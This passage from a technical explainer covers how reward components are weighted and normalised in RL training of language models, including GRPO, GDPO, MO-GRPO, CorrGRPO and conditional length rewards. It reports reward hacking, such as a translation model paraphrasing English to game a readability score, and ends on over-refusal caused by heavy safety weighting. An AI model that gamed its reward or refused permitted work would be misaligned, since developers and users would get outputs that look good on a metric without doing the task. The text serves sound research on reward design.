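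The usual precaution is to test with a different checker from the one used in training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used other language models for the final VeriScore evaluation, and replaced the 8-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o. This makes it less likely that the policy merely learned to score well with one particular model. But training and evaluation both split the answer into claims, searched Google and asked a language model to judge the claims. A weakness in that method, such as accepting vague claims, would inflate both the training reward and the test score. Li and colleagues have somewhat stronger evidence on this point, because their training reward used no web search and precision still improved on tests that did.

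Two tests on biography questions gave very different results. Chen, Asai and colleagues reported that their reward cut the share of wrong claims by Qwen3-8B from 76% to 46%. When Luo and colleagues trained the same model with the same kind of reward, their combined score on biographies rose from 39.9 to 40.1. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because the second score also depends on the number of supported claims and the training prompts were different. But a reader cannot tell from either result how much more truthful the model became.

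Human checks would help, but they are rare in this work. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did none and acknowledge that their training may have fitted the model to VeriScore's quirks. They considered the cost prohibitive, citing an estimate of $4 per answer. Wu and colleagues had people examine answers to 200 questions, which would cost about $800 per model at that price.

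## Tool calling and the rescaling of rewards

A tool call is much easier to check than a biography. When a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Oslo, a language model with access to outside software can write a structured request that names a weather function, the city and the date. A program compares this request with a known correct one. Developers usually also reward the correct format, because a request with missing or misplaced parts will fail.

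One widely used reward scores correctness from −3 to 3 and format as 0 or 1. Adding the two scores gives each a weight of 1, but correctness can vary by six points and format by only one. A component's effective weight depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its assigned weight.

### From assigned weight to effective weight

The DeepSeek-V3.2 version of GRPO only subtracts the prompt's average from each rollout's total. The original method also divides by the standard deviation of the totals, a measure of how widely they spread:

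advantage = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

Suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt, and the developer sets weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for speed. The last column is for GDPO, a different method covered later in this section.

| Answer | Accuracy | Speed | Total | GRPO advantage | With separate rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and fast | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.82 | +1.41 | +1.0 |
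| Accurate but slow | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Less accurate but fast | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Less accurate and slow | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 | −1.41 | −1.0 |

In this group, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and speed 0.4. The two are uncorrelated, since the accurate answers are no faster on average than the others. Although accuracy has four times the weight, GRPO gives the accurate but slow answer the same advantage as the less accurate but fast one.

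The reason takes one line of algebra, which Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, set out for unweighted sums. Any score equals its group average plus its standard deviation times a standardised score z, which says how many standard deviations the rollout lies above the average. Subtracting the group average leaves

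R − average R = w1 × s1 × z1 + w2 × s2 × z2

where s1 and s2 are the standard deviations. For uncorrelated components, influence is therefore proportional to weight times standard deviation. Here that is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for accuracy and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for speed. To give accuracy four times the influence of speed in this group, the developer would need weights of about 0.94 and 0.06.

GRPO divides both parts by the same number, so the balance between them stays the same. The division does change how much one prompt counts relative to another. It also cancels the overall size of the weights, because doubling every weight doubles the standard deviation of the totals too. The advantages therefore stay the same, and the KL penalty keeps its relative strength.

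Effective weights change during training even when the assigned weights are fixed. A pass-or-fail component has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the rollouts pass, 0.3 when 90% pass and 0.1 when 99% pass. Its influence therefore shrinks as the model masters the task, and components that still vary come to dominate.

A widely varying score may also be mostly noise. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) tested GRPO with 50 possible actions and three rewards. All three rewards were based on the same true value of each action, but with random noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, although they reflected the true value more reliably.

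Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that whether this is a fault depends on what the developer meant by the weights. If 0.8 and 0.2 express an exchange rate between raw scores, so that a gain of 0.2 in accuracy and a gain of 0.8 in speed are each worth 0.16, GRPO has applied them correctly. If the developer meant accuracy to have four times as much influence on training as speed, GRPO is off by a factor of four.

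### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, changed the order of the steps. Its method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, first normalizes each component separately by subtracting its group average and dividing by its group standard deviation. It then multiplies the results by the weights and adds them. Finally, it rescales the sums across the whole training batch so that advantages do not grow with the number of components. Without that last step, some runs failed to converge.

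In the four-answer example, every rescaled score is +1 or −1, and the table's last column shows the sums before the batch step. Accuracy now has four times the influence of speed, which matches the ratio of their weights. The developer has to apply the weights after the rescaling, because a weight applied earlier multiplies both the scores and their standard deviation and cancels out.

The researchers' example uses two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, so each rollout's total reward is 0, 1 or 2. In one case, the first rollout fails both tests and the second passes one, for totals of 0 and 1. In the other, the first rollout still fails both tests and the second passes both, for totals of 0 and 2.

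| Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071 and +0.7071 | −0.7071 and +0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071 and +0.7071 | −1.4142 and +1.4142 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts, while the earlier table divides by the full number. GRPO divides a gap of 2 by a standard deviation twice as large as it uses for a gap of 1, so passing both tests is reinforced no more strongly than passing one. GDPO normalizes each test's reward separately, to ±0.7071, and adds the results. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that passing both tests deserves the stronger signal.

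GRPO also does not distinguish between rollouts that reach the same total reward in different ways. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study on training models to describe images, makes this point about captions scored for correctness, coverage and style. A correct but sparse caption and a fuller one with more errors can have equal totals and receive the same advantage. This loses information only if the developer does not consider the two captions equally good.

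### The tool-calling experiment

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They trained each for 100 steps on about 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question. The format reward was 1 if all the required fields appeared in the right order. The correctness reward gave credit for the right tool, parameter names and values, and was scaled to range from −3 to 3. For a call with two parameters, one wrong value lowers the correctness reward from 3 to 1.5, a drop larger than the maximum format reward.

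The test was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and the results for the trained models are averages over five runs:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
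| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on every measure, but most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. The smaller model gained 15 points of accuracy with GDPO and 12 with GRPO. Switching to GDPO helped the larger model less, particularly in format. Neither method helped much with multi-turn tasks, where the smaller model scored 2.0% with GRPO and 2.5% with GDPO.

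The 0% is the most surprising result, because leaving out the division is a simpler way to make totals of 0 and 2 distinguishable from 0 and 1. But it also changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose that four rollouts are equally correct and only one has the right format. Their totals differ by 1, and with the division the well-formatted rollout gets an advantage of 1.5. In another group, all four have the same format, but one scores 3 for correctness and the rest score −3. With the division, the best rollout in this group also gets 1.5. Without it, the two advantages are 0.75 and 4.5. Prompts that could teach the model the format then count a sixth as much as prompts about correctness, which is probably part of the reason the model never learned the format.

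Olaleye and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, using smaller batches, more steps and different rewards, and found a less consistent advantage for GDPO. With rewards for accuracy and format alone, GRPO scored 0.479 on held-out questions and GDPO scored 0.474, averaged over seven runs. With an added length reward, GRPO scored 0.397 and GDPO 0.446, but the GRPO runs varied widely. With a fourth reward for structure, GRPO scored 0.519 and GDPO 0.516, from two runs each. All these rewards lay between 0 and 1, so there was no six-to-one difference in range for separate rescaling to correct.

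During training, GDPO achieved a weighted reward 7% higher than GRPO with three rewards and 13% higher with four. However, with four rewards, the model trained with GDPO was no more accurate on new questions than the one trained with GRPO.

### Translators that stopped translating

In 2025, Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed rescaling each reward component separately, with equal weights and without the batch step. They trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for faithfulness to the original and another for readability. The readability scores varied more, so they had the larger effective weight under GRPO.

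Training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its faithfulness score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example from the study, the model paraphrased the English text instead of translating it into Japanese, which avoided the readability formula's penalty for difficult Japanese words. From the same starting point, MO-GRPO raised readability to 0.69 and faithfulness to 0.66. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the MO-GRPO translations to those of the starting model in 68.8% of comparisons, against 35.6% for GRPO.

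Translation into Chinese went wrong in the same way. After GRPO training, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not help, as 70.7% of outputs were then not in Chinese. The division does not change the balance between reward components within a prompt, so removing it could not restore that balance.

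The readability score was flawed because it did not measure readability in Chinese. Rescaling limited the damage without correcting this flaw, and fixing the score worked almost as well as rescaling. When the researchers added a large penalty for text that was not Chinese, the share of such outputs fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. The win rate against the starting model rose from 33.2% to 71.5% with GRPO, but only from 71.7% to 74.0% with MO-GRPO.

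Ichihara and colleagues also prove that multiplying a component's scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them never changes how MO-GRPO ranks the rollouts. The change of token units that shifted the balance in the first section's example would therefore have no effect with MO-GRPO.

Equal influence is not always useful, though. In another experiment, one reward came from a model that tends to favour long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's score on the first from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. The researchers consider this the right outcome when two important goals conflict. A developer willing to accept somewhat worse lengths for better answers would prefer GRPO's result, and would have to add unequal weights to MO-GRPO to get it. The researchers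 acknowledge that equal weights are unsuitable for goals that differ in priority, such as safety and style.

### What separate rescaling costs

A developer who scores correctness from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1 may have chosen the different scales to make correctness matter more. Rescaling each reward separately removes that emphasis unless the developer restores it through the weights, so weights tuned for one method cannot simply be reused with the other.

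GDPO also makes the exchange rate between accuracy and speed vary from prompt to prompt. Olaleye and colleagues show that it in effect divides each component's weight by the standard deviation of that component's scores on the prompt. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for speed, and the speed score falls by 0.001 per token. With the plain weighted sum, one percentage point of accuracy is worth 40 extra tokens on every prompt. With GDPO, it is worth 160 in the four-answer group, where the speed scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, but would be worth only 20 if that standard deviation were 0.05. A developer who has settled on how long users will wait for a better answer therefore has good reason to keep the plain sum.

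The same division can turn a trivial difference into a strong signal, although a component that is exactly constant still has no effect. In the tool-calling runs of Olaleye and colleagues, the length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among answers that earned it. Suppose four such answers score 0.61, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.63 for length. Their standard deviation is about 0.008, so the last answer's lead of 0.01 over the average becomes 1.22. At the study's length weight of 0.3, this adds 0.37 to the advantage before the batch step, whereas in a plain sum it would add 0.003 to the reward. The researchers suggest that part of GDPO's training may have gone to such noise.

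GRPO has a similar weakness. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training for multi-step tasks, proves that dividing by a small standard deviation makes the updates noisier. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, so the problem arises only when the total barely varies, whereas with separate rescaling it arises when any one component barely varies.

A related problem is that one rare success can account for much of an update. If one rollout in 16 passes a test, its rescaled score is 3.75 and each of the others gets −0.25, so it accounts for half of the total adjustment. Bai and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan found that updates often depended on a few rollouts in this way when they applied GDPO's rescaling to a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction-following and writing tasks. Their alternative compresses large gaps between scores before putting the components on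 a common scale.

A simpler compromise is to rescale each reward component using a fixed average and standard deviation, measured once before training. This removes accidental differences in units and keeps the trade-off between components the same for every prompt. Ichihara and colleagues tried it on their Japanese translation task and saw no reward hacking, although MO-GRPO did slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than rescaling within each group. They also warn that these statistics differ between kinds of text, and that measuring them on unsuitable data can make training unstable.

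Evidence for separate rescaling also comes from outside tool use and translation. *Two is better than one* (2026) used a model's certainty about its own answers as one of two rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With separate rescaling, accuracy stayed near its peak through training. When the rewards were added before rescaling, accuracy peaked early and then slowly declined. However, rescaled weights do not always have the intended effect. In the NVIDIA study's mathematics experiments, moderate changes to the length weight made little difference. Other methods adjust the weights during training based on how quickly the model is learning each component.

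### Correlated components

Rescaling gives every reward component the same spread but does not change the correlations between them. Suppose accuracy and speed have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling, and their correlation is −0.5, so slower answers tend to be more accurate. The covariance between speed and the advantage is then 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.2, which means faster answers receive lower advantages on average even though speed has a positive weight. If the correlation were +0.5, the covariance would be +0.6, of which 0.4 would come from speed's correlation with accuracy.

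*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum and changes only the divisor, which in GRPO is the standard deviation of the total reward. The variance of a total is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of components, including each with itself, so a component scored on a large scale dominates it. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which do not depend on scale. For two components, the divisor becomes the square root of 2 + 2 × their correlation. This is 1.41 if they are uncorrelated and 2 if they are identical, so training takes smaller steps when the components largely repeat each other.

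If a reward has only one component, adding an exact copy of it doubles both the sum and the divisor, so the advantage does not change. But the copied component still counts double against any other component. Hu and colleagues show that CorrGRPO's update for each prompt points in the same direction as GRPO's and differs only in size. CorrGRPO therefore does not correct an unintended balance of effective weights within a prompt.

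On a tool-calling test, 67.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's calls were completely correct after training with CorrGRPO, compared with 63.4% after GRPO. The test set had only 80 examples, so the gain is about three more correct calls. On the API-Bank benchmark, three models gained between 1.1 and 3.9 points. These results are somewhat surprising because CorrGRPO's divisor ignores how widely the scores spread, much like the version of GRPO that failed to teach the format in the NVIDIA experiment. Hu and colleagues used larger models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which may have needed less help with format.

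They compared CorrGRPO with GDPO only on writing code, with seven reward components. For the largest model, the average pass rate over four benchmarks was 47.3% with GRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 51.5% with CorrGRPO. For the three smaller models, GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes four failed attempts to rescale reward components separately for a model that searches the web. Verma blames correlation between the components, because searches that found the right answer also tended to use their sources well and to cost more. The evidence is weak, because the four versions also differed in other ways and one ran out of memory.

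A more radical remedy, called whitening, transforms the components so that they are uncorrelated before applying the weights. Olaleye and colleagues show that this can turn a reward into a penalty. With weights of 1.0 and 0.3, this happens to the component with the smaller weight whenever the correlation exceeds 0.55. In their mathematics runs, a model earned the format reward only if its answer was also correct, so the format and correctness rewards were almost identical at first. Whitening then gave the highest advantages to correct answers in the wrong format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. The researchers advise developers to merge rewards that measure nearly the same thing, or to leave them unwhitened.

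## Correct answers against short ones in mathematics

In mathematics, rewards for accuracy and speed often conflict, because rewarding short answers discourages the long reasoning that hard problems can require. Rewards for correctness and format seldom conflict in tool use, since a correct tool call usually has the right format too.

### Token counts and waiting time

Developers who want faster answers usually reward shorter ones. On a given machine, a model generates tokens at a fairly steady rate, so 8,000 tokens take about twice as long as 4,000. Token count is also unaffected by server load, which changes clock time.

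Text length is a poorer guide to total time once the model uses outside tools. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timely Machine* that total time is then the time spent writing plus the time spent waiting for tools. If a model writes for 2 seconds and waits 50 for a tool, halving its text saves 1 second out of 52.

Running steps in parallel also weakens the link between token count and completion time. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, compared two of its models on a set of software repair tasks. The newer one used 5% fewer tokens per task (3.52 million against 3.72 million) but finished in 27% less time (22.8 minutes against 31.3). The company credits improvements such as parallel tool calls. Completion time also depends on hardware and serving, since MiniMax sells the same model at 50 and at 100 tokens per second.

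A model that solves mathematics problems without tools, on fixed hardware, avoids all these complications, and there length is a good measure of time.

### Four weights for one length limit

In the NVIDIA study that introduced GDPO, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on 40,000 competition-level problems for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. An answer earned a correctness reward of 1 if its final result matched the known solution, and a length reward of 1 if it had at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and set the length weight to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

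They then tested each model on five sets of problems, with 16 answers per question and a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer. The table shows results for the AIME 2024 competition, where the untrained model exceeded this limit most often, and the average across all five sets.

| Method | Length weight | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy | Average over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
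| Untrained | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO | 1.00 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO | 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 67.8% | 1.0% |
| GRPO | 0.50 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 68.7% | 0.9% |
| GRPO | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 68.8% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 1.00 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| GDPO | 0.50 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 68.6% | 0.5% |
| GDPO | 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 69.3% | 1.6% |

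Every setting almost eliminated answers over the length limit. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often AIME answers ran over the limit, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 made overruns slightly rarer, the opposite of what a developer would expect. Overruns became clearly more common only at 0.25, where more than 95% of answers still stayed within the limit.

The small differences are weak evidence. Each AIME 2024 figure comes from 480 answers to 30 questions, so a single answer changes it by 0.2 percentage points. With GRPO, AIME accuracy rose by about one point with each cut in the weight, but one point is only about five answers, and the study reports one result per setting.

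Liu and colleagues explain the result by saying that when one goal is much easier than another, the model often maximises the easier reward whatever the weights. Here the length goal is easier, because a model can stop before 4,000 tokens on any problem but can't always find the correct answer. Their training curves for a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, fit this account. The length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell. The correctness reward then recovered, more fully with GDPO than with GRPO, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

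### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example suggests another reason why the weights had so little effect. Suppose that long reasoning solves a problem 55% of the time and always exceeds the limit, while short reasoning solves it 40% of the time and always stays within the limit. With a correctness weight of 1 and a length weight of w, the average reward is 0.55 for long reasoning and 0.40 + w for short reasoning. Short reasoning has the higher average reward whenever w is above 0.15, and all four length weights in the experiment are above that.

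If the length reward goes only to correct answers, short reasoning receives it 40% of the time, so its average reward is 0.40 + 0.40 × w. It now has the higher average reward only at weights above 0.375.

| Length weight | Long reasoning | Short, length always counts | Short, length counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
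| 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.40 | 0.80 |

When length always counts, the switching point is the difference between the two success rates. When length counts only for correct answers, the switching point is that difference divided by the success rate of short reasoning. Counting length only for correct answers therefore matters most on problems that short reasoning seldom solves. If long reasoning succeeds 30% of the time and short reasoning 5%, the switching point rises from 0.25 to 5. If the rates are 95% and 94%, it stays at about 0.01, so the model still learns to be brief on easy problems.

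The arithmetic and the researchers' explanation are compatible, but they imply different results for a very small weight. By the arithmetic, a weight of 0.1 should bring long reasoning back wherever it helps this much. If the model optimizes the easier reward first, even 0.1 might not be low enough. Liu and colleagues tested nothing below 0.25, so their experiment can't show which result would occur. The thresholds also assume a plain weighted sum, but GDPO rescales each reward separately, which would shift the thresholds from problem to problem.

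### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

A conditional reward is a component that an answer can earn only if another component has reached a set level. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a length reward that required a correct answer. At a length weight of 1, the totals are:

| Answer | Plain length reward | Conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | 2 | 2 |
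| Correct, too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, too long | 0 | 0 |

Under the plain reward, a quick wrong answer earns the same reward as a slow correct one. The condition lowers the reward for the quick wrong answer and leaves the reward for correct answers unchanged.

With GDPO and a length weight of 1, adding the condition raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the untrained model's 85.6%. On the easier MATH set, accuracy was 93.9% with either reward, and the share over the limit rose only from 0.1% to 1.4%. The condition made the most difference on the harder problems, as the arithmetic suggests it should. It also reduced the early drop in correctness during training.

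GRPO gained less from the same change. Its AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of its answers now exceeded the limit. Across the five sets, this weight left average accuracy at 68.3% and raised overruns from 0.9% to 10.7%.

The researchers then varied the weight on the conditional reward:

| Method | Length weight | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy | Average over the limit |
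|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.00 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GRPO | 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 70.0% | 14.6% |
| GRPO | 0.50 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 70.4% | 17.1% |
| GRPO | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 70.6% | 20.2% |
| GDPO | 1.00 | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| GDPO | 0.75 | 56.0% | 31.9% | 70.4% | 12.1% |
| GDPO | 0.50 | 57.7% | 32.1% | 70.8% | 12.3% |
| GDPO | 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

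With both methods, each cut in the weight now led to more long answers, so the weight's effect was more predictable than before, though still uneven. With GDPO, nearly all the change on AIME came between weights of 1 and 0.75, and the extra length did not improve accuracy there. A developer who cared mainly about such problems would have kept the weight at 1. With GRPO, lower weights improved accuracy but also led to many more overruns.

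*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that applying a length reward only to correct answers gave both higher accuracy and shorter answers than applying it to all answers.

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for a less clear-cut task, predicting what a shopper will search for next. Trained for quality alone, the model scored 73.2% with a median of 62 tokens of reasoning. With a length penalty on every answer, it at first scored 72.8% with only 6 tokens, but by the end of training it had stopped reasoning altogether and its score had fallen to 64.8%. Its search phrases had become more fluent but much less relevant to what the shopper had been looking at.

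The researchers then penalised length only in answers that passed a quality threshold, and only beyond a fixed allowance of tokens. Quality rose to 74.0%, with a median length of 42 tokens. They made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much the quality threshold contributed. Replacing the fixed allowance with a separate one for each input cut the median to 24 tokens and raised quality to 75.2%.

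### Three rewards for writing code

Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 programming problems, again with a conditional length reward. The main component of the reward was the share of test cases the program passed. The model received the length reward only if its answer was within the limit and its program passed every test. In some runs they added a third component, equal to 1 if the program ran without a compilation or runtime error. The figures below are averages over four test sets.

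| Training | Tests passed | Answers over the limit | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With GDPO, the third reward cut the share of programs with errors by about a third and left overruns unchanged, but the pass rate fell on all four sets, possibly because the reward had no condition. A program that ran without errors but printed the wrong result still earned it. With GRPO, however, the pass rate rose on three of the four sets. Adding a condition to the third reward would have tested this explanation, but it would also have stopped rewarding partly correct programs for running.

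The condition makes the reward jump when a short program passes its last test. Suppose such a program passes nine of ten tests and each reward component has a weight of 1. Passing the tenth test adds 0.1 for the pass rate and 1 for length, whereas passing the ninth added only 0.1. Correctness therefore has a much higher effective weight near the threshold than elsewhere.

### Correct answers that still lose

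A length penalty applied only to correct answers can still teach a model to avoid some of them. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct and three wrong answers. After the penalty, the correct answers score 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong ones score 0. The average is 0.255, which is higher than the longest correct answer's score of 0.2. That answer's advantage falls from 1 to −0.17, so training makes it less likely.

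*SmartThinker* (2026) derives the largest length weight that avoids this. In its scheme, wrong answers have a length score of 0 and correct ones have a score of 0 or less:

largest weight = share of wrong answers / (average length score − lowest length score)

Suppose three of four answers are correct, with length scores of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.6, and the wrong answer has a length score of 0. The average length score is −0.225, and the largest safe weight is 0.25 / 0.375, or about 0.67. Above that, the longest correct answer earns less than the average reward. If all four are correct and differ in length, the limit is zero, since any length penalty puts the longest below average. A developer may want this on an easy problem, but on a hard one it can suppress reasoning that the model needed.

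Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, attribute part of the problem to wrong answers, which count as zeros in the average length and so pull it down. If correct answers average 4,000 tokens and half of all answers are correct, GRPO in effect compares a correct answer's length with 2,000 tokens. The gap between two correct answers stays the same, but every correct answer loses some of its lead over the wrong ones. They instead compare lengths only among correct answers and multiply the length signal by the share of answers that are correct, which reduces the pressure to shorten answers to hard problems.

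They tested it on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length control | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Standard length penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

Peng and colleagues warn mainly about hard problems, but the standard penalty did the most harm on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, where it shortened answers by 78%. Evidently, a model can learn to skip necessary steps on easy problems too.

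Some developers go further and reward longer reasoning where it helps. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) found that a penalty based on the lengths of correct answers could still make answers shorter but less accurate, and added a reward for longer reasoning on difficult questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves of the answers to each question. It rewards length if the longer half is more accurate, brevity if the shorter half is, and neither if they tie. *AALC* (2025) ties the reward for brevity to the model's overall accuracy instead of to each answer, phasing it in as accuracy on held-out problems approaches a target.

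### Rewards for measured time and cost

Developers have begun to reward faster completion directly in models that use tools or work in parallel. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains groups of cooperating agents, notes that standard training gives no credit for finishing sooner. Training can encourage speed through a penalty for taking longer, or through a time limit within which a faster group gets more done. MiniMax's *Forge*, the system behind the model in the software-repair comparison, includes relative completion time in the reward so that the model learns to run tasks in parallel.

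In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pass work to larger models and other tools. Their reward includes dollar cost and elapsed time, each weighted by a user's stated preferences, and an attempt that fails to solve the task earns nothing. On τ²-Bench, a test of tool use, the trained model called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps and still beat an agent that used a large model for every step.

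Ma and colleagues reward a model for meeting a deadline. A late answer earns zero even if it is correct. A wrong answer on time earns a small fixed amount, and a correct one earns more, plus a small bonus that grows as the answer gets closer to the deadline. This makes sense if the user has set aside the time anyway. With only three quarters of the time a problem normally took, Qwen3-8B finished 30.0% of AIME problems on time before training and 53.3% after. Most of the gain came from an earlier stage of training on worked examples, which had already raised the figure to 46.7%. Accuracy under the same limit rose only from 26.7% to 33.3%.

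Other rewards count only the part of the work that someone has to wait for. *Parason* (2026) trains a model to split its reasoning into parallel branches and rewards it for shortening the critical path (the longest chain of steps that must happen in order) relative to the total number of tokens. The speech model in *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) can reason while the user is talking, and the latency penalty covers only the thinking that remains after the user stops.

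Cursor, a company that makes a programming assistant, combines several counts into one measure of effort. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the measure x is a weighted mix of different kinds of tokens, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k × (1 − q))

where k and q set the curvature. With illustrative values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of effort cost 2.0, but three more units after the first 99 cost only 0.3. The curve pushes the model to be quick on easy requests without punishing it heavily for persisting with hard ones. Cursor reports that the model learned to make several tool calls at once. The company also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can magnify trivial differences between equally correct attempts.

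*FrogNano* (2026), which trains a smaller coding agent, applies a similar curve to successful attempts only. There is no penalty up to a set length, and each doubling beyond that lowers the reward by the same amount. Exempting failed attempts leaves the agent free to explore.

### When a conditional reward is the wrong tool

*What Broke & Why* recommends making secondary rewards depend on whether the answer is correct. This makes sense for brevity, since few people want a fast wrong answer, but it is too broad as a general rule.

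A conditional length reward fails when a late answer is useless, because it puts no direct pressure on wrong answers to be short, and users have to wait for those too. Even in the best GDPO run, about one AIME answer in eight ran over the limit. A developer with a firm deadline should reverse the condition, as Ma and colleagues do, and give credit for correctness only if the answer is on time. The same applies to any other requirement an answer must meet to be usable. The speech model, for example, gets no credit for a correct answer if it starts to reply before the user has finished.

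Rewarding short answers only when they are correct also helps little when hardly any rollouts are correct. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they all get zero for both rewards and the model learns nothing from them. The RecGPT team compares lengths only when at least two answers to the same input are good enough, and otherwise trains on quality alone. This works because its quality score gives partial credit. With a strict right-or-wrong score, the developer first needs easier problems or a better starting model.

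An unreliable checker makes this problem worse, because a wrong answer that it accepts also receives the conditional length reward. At a length weight of 1, a short wrong answer marked correct earns 2 instead of 1. The RecGPT team warns that a length reward built on a weak quality signal helps the model exploit that signal more efficiently.

Some qualities, such as safety, matter whether or not the answer is correct. A wrong answer can still contain dangerous instructions, and a safety reward that only correct answers can earn would do nothing to discourage them.

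## Helpfulness and a limit on harm

When a reward is a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety, a large enough gain in helpfulness will offset some loss of safety, however heavily the developer weights safety. This is a sensible way to balance accuracy against waiting time, but few developers would want any amount of helpfulness to offset giving instructions for building a weapon. The alternative is a constraint, a limit that one quality must meet while training maximises another.

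A weight makes sense when every further improvement is worth something, as with speed, and a limit makes sense when the developer can name an acceptable level and sees little value in going beyond it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives the example of a probability of harm of at most 5%, and contrasts this with tuning abstract penalty coefficients. Someone may well know whether a 5% chance of harm is too high even if they have no opinion on whether safety should have a weight of 2 or 5.

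### Over-refusal

Too much weight on safety has a cost of its own. Suppose a safety grader that reacts to alarming words scores four replies like this:

| Request | Reply | Helpfulness | Safety |
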